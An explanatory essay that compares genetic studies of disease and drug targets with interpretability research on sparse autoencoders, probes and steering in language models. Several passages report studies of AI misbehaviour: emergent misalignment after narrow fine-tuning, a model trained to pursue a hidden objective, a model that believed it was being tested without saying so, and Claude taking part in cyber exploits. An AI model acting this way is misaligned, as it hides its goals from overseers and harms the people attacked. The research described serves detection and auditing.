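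To predict common diseases, geneticists have to add up the small effects of many variants. In 2018 Khera and colleagues calculated a polygenic score for coronary artery disease from 6.6 million variants and tested it on 288,978 people in the UK Biobank. The 8% with the highest scores had at least three times everyone else's odds of having the disease. The score can help a doctor decide who should start taking cholesterol drugs early, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a particular patient's arteries.

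A score can predict a trait without explaining it because it uses any variant correlated with the trait, whatever the reason. In 2022 Okbay and colleagues built a score for years of schooling from data on about 3 million people, and it accounted for 12–16% of the variance. When they controlled for the parents' scores, about half the association disappeared. Parents with high scores tend to have more education and money, and their children benefit from both as well as from the variants they inherit. The score predicts equally well whatever the cause of the association, but it loses accuracy in people unlike those in the original sample.

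### PCSK9 and the choice of drug targets

A gene can be useful to a drug company without explaining a disease, as long as a drug can alter its protein and there is some evidence that doing so will help patients. The best-known example is *PCSK9*, whose protein destroys the receptors that remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 French researchers found mutations in this gene in families with very high cholesterol. The mutations turned out to make the protein more active, which raised the question of what happens to people in whom it is less active.

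Cohen and colleagues answered this in 2006, using a study that had followed Americans for 15 years. Among the black participants, 2.6% had a mutation that disabled one copy of the gene. These carriers had 28% lower LDL cholesterol and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease than non-carriers. A milder variant, which 3.2% of the white participants carried, was associated with 15% lower LDL and 47% lower risk. Researchers also found a healthy woman with no working copy, so blocking the protein seemed likely to be safe.

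Regulators approved the first two drugs that block PCSK9 in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 people with cardiovascular disease, one of these drugs cut LDL cholesterol by 59%. Over about two years, 9.8% of those given the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event, compared with 11.3% of those given a placebo. The genetic evidence had predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, probably because people with the protective variants have low cholesterol from birth, while the patients had it for only about two years.

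Few variants have effects as large as these. But a variant with a tiny effect can still point to a good drug target, because its effect is the product of two quantities:

variant's effect on trait = variant's effect on protein × protein's effect on trait

Suppose that losing all of a protein's activity would cut cholesterol by 50%, and that smaller losses would have proportional effects. A common variant that reduces the activity by 2% would then cut cholesterol by 1%, which is the effect a GWAS would measure. This effect is small because the variant barely changes the protein. A drug that blocks 80% of the activity would cut cholesterol by 40%. Statins, the most widely used cholesterol drugs, fit this pattern. They block the product of *HMGCR*, a gene whose common variants change cholesterol only slightly.

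Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether this holds for drugs in general. They checked 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3% of pairs. Supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the first human trials to approval. If 9% of unsupported pairs succeed, about 23% of supported pairs do, so most supported pairs still fail.

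The advantage was larger when geneticists were more confident that they had the right gene, but it did not depend detectably on the size of the variant's effect or on how common the variant was. Evidence from single-gene diseases, where the gene is usually clear, raised the chance of success 3.7-fold. For choosing drugs, then, it matters much more that the evidence identifies the right unit (the fifth premise) than that the trait has one main cause (the third).

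These figures are retrospective, and in most cases geneticists found the supporting evidence after the drug programme had begun. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls *PCSK9* an outlier and considers it unclear how much a company would gain by using genetics to choose targets. However, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that evidence from single-gene diseases did predict later approvals. The 2.6-fold figure has also been hard for others to reproduce because it relies on a commercial database. *ct-validation* offers open software for repeating the analysis with public data.

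A higher success rate among drugs in trials also doesn't mean that most genetic findings lead to drugs. Minikel and colleagues counted how many genes linked to type 2 diabetes are targets of approved drugs. Of 19 genes in which single mutations cause forms of the disease, four (21%) are. Of 217 genes that only GWASs had linked to it by 2020, one is (0.46%), and of 645 that GWASs have added since, two are (0.31%). A GWAS of a polygenic disease produces a very long list of genes, and almost none of them have led to drugs so far.

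A protein can also be a good drug target without genetic support, because acting on it can help treat a disease it doesn't cause. The serotonin transporter is the target of common antidepressants, even though the famous variant in its gene has no detectable effect on depression. Minikel and colleagues list it among the targets of drugs that manage symptoms across many conditions, and such drugs have genetic support less often.

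### Detecting a known concept

Researchers have tried to use latents to detect a concept they already have in mind, to control what a model does, and to discover something they had not thought of. For detection, the main competitor is a linear probe, which is a direction in activation space that researchers fit to labelled examples. The simplest way to get one is to subtract one average from another:

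w = average activation on coffee text − average activation on other text

A new passage counts as coffee text if the dot product of its activation with w is high enough. This method takes a few minutes and doesn't require a feature dictionary.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods for detecting concepts, using sets of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Methods that learn from labelled examples were given 144 per concept. The test passages included hard cases that used a related word in another sense. For coffee, this might be a passage about the programming language Java. Taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods. SAEs were not competitive, even though the concepts came from the labels of their own latents, so each concept had a latent that should have detected it.

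A single latent may carry too little information, but using many at once didn't help much either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE latents and on ordinary activations for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They expected latents to help when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, because a probe could start from a dictionary of concepts. Latents did better on some datasets, but the paper found that combining SAE probes with ordinary ones was not consistently better than combining ordinary ones alone. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same team describes a pattern that candidate gene researchers would recognise, in which promising results for SAEs kept appearing and then vanishing once the team looked hard for a strong alternative.

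Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE latents with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request unlike those in the training examples. The test should have favoured latents, because a probe might learn to detect rudeness and miss a polite harmful request, whereas a latent that really stands for harm should work on both rude and polite ones. The linear probes still did better. Partly because of this result, the team announced in 2025 that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

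A linear probe is the closest thing in a network to a polygenic score. Both are weighted sums that researchers fit directly to what they want to predict, so both pick up anything that correlates with it. A latent is more like a variant from a general map of the genome, made without this trait in mind. An SAE also discards part of the activation, and an ordinary probe can use any information about the concept in that part, while the latents can't. For both reasons, it would have been surprising if latents had detected concepts better than probes. But a probe that detects a concept well doesn't explain it, just as the polygenic score for schooling doesn't explain schooling.

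### Controlling behaviour

*AxBench* also tested control. Wu and colleagues asked each method to work a concept into answers to ordinary requests, and a language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the request and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any grade of 0 makes the score 0. If steering is so strong that the model writes only "coffee", the answer therefore scores 0.

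Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with SAE latents did worse than steering with the difference between two average activations. This is weak evidence against latents as descriptions of a network, because companies train chatbots to follow instructions, and no method of altering activations beat a plain request. But it does show that someone who wants a model to talk about coffee has no practical reason to look for its coffee latent.

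In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) thought SAEs had done badly because their latents were poorly labelled. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity matched the tag, counting both precision and recall. They dropped latents with little influence on the model's output and tuned the steering strength for each of the rest. Steering with these latents worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

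The improvement supports the idea that a wrong label can hide a useful latent, but the comparison is not quite the same. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, so they tested concepts that already had a good latent. A user with a particular concept in mind may not find one. Their method also needs labelled text, and anyone who has that can fit a probe instead.

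### Discovering something unknown

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, draw a distinction that accounts for most of these results. SAEs lost on tasks where the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it, but they have done well when the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wants a concept as the answer. A probe can't help answer such a question because the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to label.

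In the headline study, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods of sorting text by topic, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

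Bad latents do less harm in generating hypotheses than in detection, because researchers can test a hypothesis without using the SAE again. If the hypothesis is about headlines, they can mark which headlines fit the description and count the clicks. If the latent missed half of the relevant headlines or had a misleading label, researchers will see this in the count. A detector has no such second stage, so it misses whatever the latent misses.

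GWAS plays a similar role in genetics, although Peng, Movva and colleagues don't make the comparison. Candidate gene researchers could test only variants they had already thought of, whereas a GWAS produces a list that nobody could have written beforehand. The list is therefore most useful to people who don't know what they are looking for, though other methods then have to check it.

Researchers have also used SAE-like dictionaries to find things they did not expect inside language models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers changed the latents, the line changed too. The model had selected its rhyme in advance, and a researcher who expected it to improvise would not have thought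 to train a probe for "rabbit".

The division isn't perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on tasks closer to discovery, including finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, and simpler methods did about as well. In a more realistic trial in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using SAEs among other tools, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. But searching the training data by meaning also worked, so the trial doesn't show that the teams needed SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues also concede that a tool for discovery will do little to reassure someone who thinks the important problems are ones of control.

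### Persona latents

A 2025 OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used features first for discovery and then for control. Other researchers had found that a chatbot fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The OpenAI team got the same result by training GPT-4o on other narrow kinds of bad answer, such as wrong medical advice, and wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

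They ran the model on the same prompts before and after the fine-tuning, and listed the latents whose activity had risen most. Then they steered with each one to see which affected the model's behaviour. The latent with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good answers also restored normal behaviour.

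This evidence resembles the evidence for *PCSK9*. In both cases, researchers searched widely and found a unit they had no strong reason to expect. They also saw the outcome move in one direction with more of that unit and in the opposite direction with less. Neither unit is the sole cause of its outcome. The OpenAI team found several other contributing latents, including some for sarcasm.

Controlling the misbehaviour would not have required a dictionary. In another 2025 study, Soligo and colleagues took the difference between the average activations of a misaligned model and a normal one, and used that direction to remove most of the misbehaviour, even from models misaligned by different training. The dictionary contributed the idea that the models had taken on a kind of character from their training text. An unlabelled direction would not have suggested this idea, though it can be checked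 in other ways.

Anthropic's team, too, now focuses on investigating particular problems. In its December 2026 update, Lindsey says the team's two main aims are to find the causes of unwanted behaviour and to monitor models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words. Monitoring has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team has already investigated incidents in which Claude took part in cyber exploits against real systems. Tracing the cause of such an incident is closer to discovery than to detection. Monitoring is mostly detection, where probes have done well.

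SAEs are one of several tools for this. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE that works on a whole turn of conversation instead of a single token. Other tools don't use a dictionary. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. A paragraph can express combinations that a list of separate labels can't. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a fluent description can be wrong, and the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

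### Networks trained on biology

SAE findings are easier to check in networks trained on biological data than in chatbots, because biologists already know a good deal about what such networks might have learned. When an SAE finds an unexpected concept in a chatbot, researchers usually have no independent record to compare it with. Evo 2, for example, is a network trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Brixi and colleagues reported in 2025 that an SAE trained on it had latents that mark where the coding segments of genes begin and end, and another that is active on viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. These latents match what biologists had found by other means.

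Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, ran a much stricter check. He trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two networks that model gene activity in single cells, and got more than 107,000 latents. He then looked up the 20 genes that most activated each latent in five databases of known biology. Depending on the layer and network, 29% to 59% of the latents matched something in the databases, such as cell division or DNA repair.

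He then ablated 50 of the best-annotated Geneformer latents, one at a time, and measured how much the network's output changed for genes that matched the latent's annotation and for all other genes. On average, the change was 23 times as large for the matching genes, but a few latents with very specific effects account for much of that figure. The median ratio was 2.36, and 20 of the 50 latents had a ratio of 2 or less. In scGPT the median was 0.98, which means no specificity, but Kendiukhov had not kept the genes' real activity levels and had to give every gene the same value, so that result may not mean much.

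The latents had passed the earlier tests, with some reservations. The last test was whether they contained knowledge of which genes control which. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and biologists have lists of the genes that many of them control. Kendiukhov used data from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had turned down one gene at a time, including 48 genes for transcription factors. If Geneformer had learned what a factor controls, turning it down should change the latents associated with its targets. Turning down a gene affected at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases he examined, but the affected latents matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors.

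Kendiukhov trained another SAE on cells from several tissues, because leukaemia cells might have been too uniform for the earlier one to learn from. This time five factors passed, but none of the original three was among them, which suggests that most of the passes were due to chance. He concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but not which genes control others, and that the problem is in Geneformer rather than the SAE.

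The first half of this conclusion fits the evidence better than the second. Both dictionaries were the same type of SAE, and both left out part of the activation, which could in principle contain information about regulation. The database of targets is also incomplete, so some failures may be errors in the database. Still, anyone who had stopped at the matching labels, or even at the ablations, would have overestimated what the network had learned. A label such as "DNA repair" can correctly describe which genes activate a latent and which outputs it affects, even though the network may not encode what turns DNA repair on.

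### The sceptics' case

Some critics think better latents would not help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the brain or the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast storms by following molecules. They argue that a network whose weights fill a large hard disk can't be reduced to an explanation a person could understand without losing what matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott point to a decade of interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and cite Google DeepMind's retreat from SAEs as the latest case. They would rather start from patterns across the whole network, and find directions for properties such as honesty by comparing activations on chosen examples.

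*EIS XIII*, a 2024 commentary on the Golden Gate Bridge work, made an earlier and more limited criticism. It said that the demonstrations were cherry-picked and that nobody had yet shown SAEs to be competitive for finding and fixing faults. The 2025 comparisons largely supported this for detection and control.

The history of genetics partly supports the broader argument. Height has thousands of causes, and nobody expects a readable account of how they all combine. But the same history is evidence against concluding that it is therefore a mistake to study the parts. An incomplete map can be useful if someone can test the leads it provides. *PCSK9* became a drug target although most of the heritability of cholesterol lies elsewhere, and Minikel and colleagues found that tiny effects were as useful a guide as large ones.

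Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer directions found from labelled examples, and these also have a mixed record. In *AxBench*, they detected concepts better than SAEs did, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict, but like SAEs, they were worse than prompting at controlling the model. They share the main limitation of probes, because someone has to decide in advance to look for a concept such as honesty.

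Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), accepts part of the case against dictionaries but is far more hopeful about studying a network's parts. He helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons that persuaded researchers to look for other units, and now thinks they misread those examples. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related ones. A neuron that seems to mix unrelated things often began by detecting one of them and later extended to the others. He describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and don't need a dictionary.

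His estimate differs greatly from the result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scorer could not interpret the median neuron in their small model. Newer models and better tools may explain some of the difference. The definition of one job may also contribute, as Cammarata acknowledges, because the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and how loosely related two things can be and still count as one job. For example, "diy" and "do it yourself" count as a single job only to someone who already sees the connection. His neurons also need the tests that exposed weak labels for latents, including checks for misses and side effects and a comparison with random directions.

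Critics of GWAS similarly asked what use thousands of tiny effects could be. Minikel and colleagues could answer with numbers because drug companies record which programmes fail as well as which succeed. Interpretability has the beginnings of such a record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a model with a deliberately hidden fault, and those equipped with the verbal descriptions found it more often than those with other tools. Nobody appears to have kept a similar tally for dictionaries in ordinary use, recording each time someone used a latent to guess the cause of a fault, whether the guess was right, and how long finding the cause would have taken without the latent.
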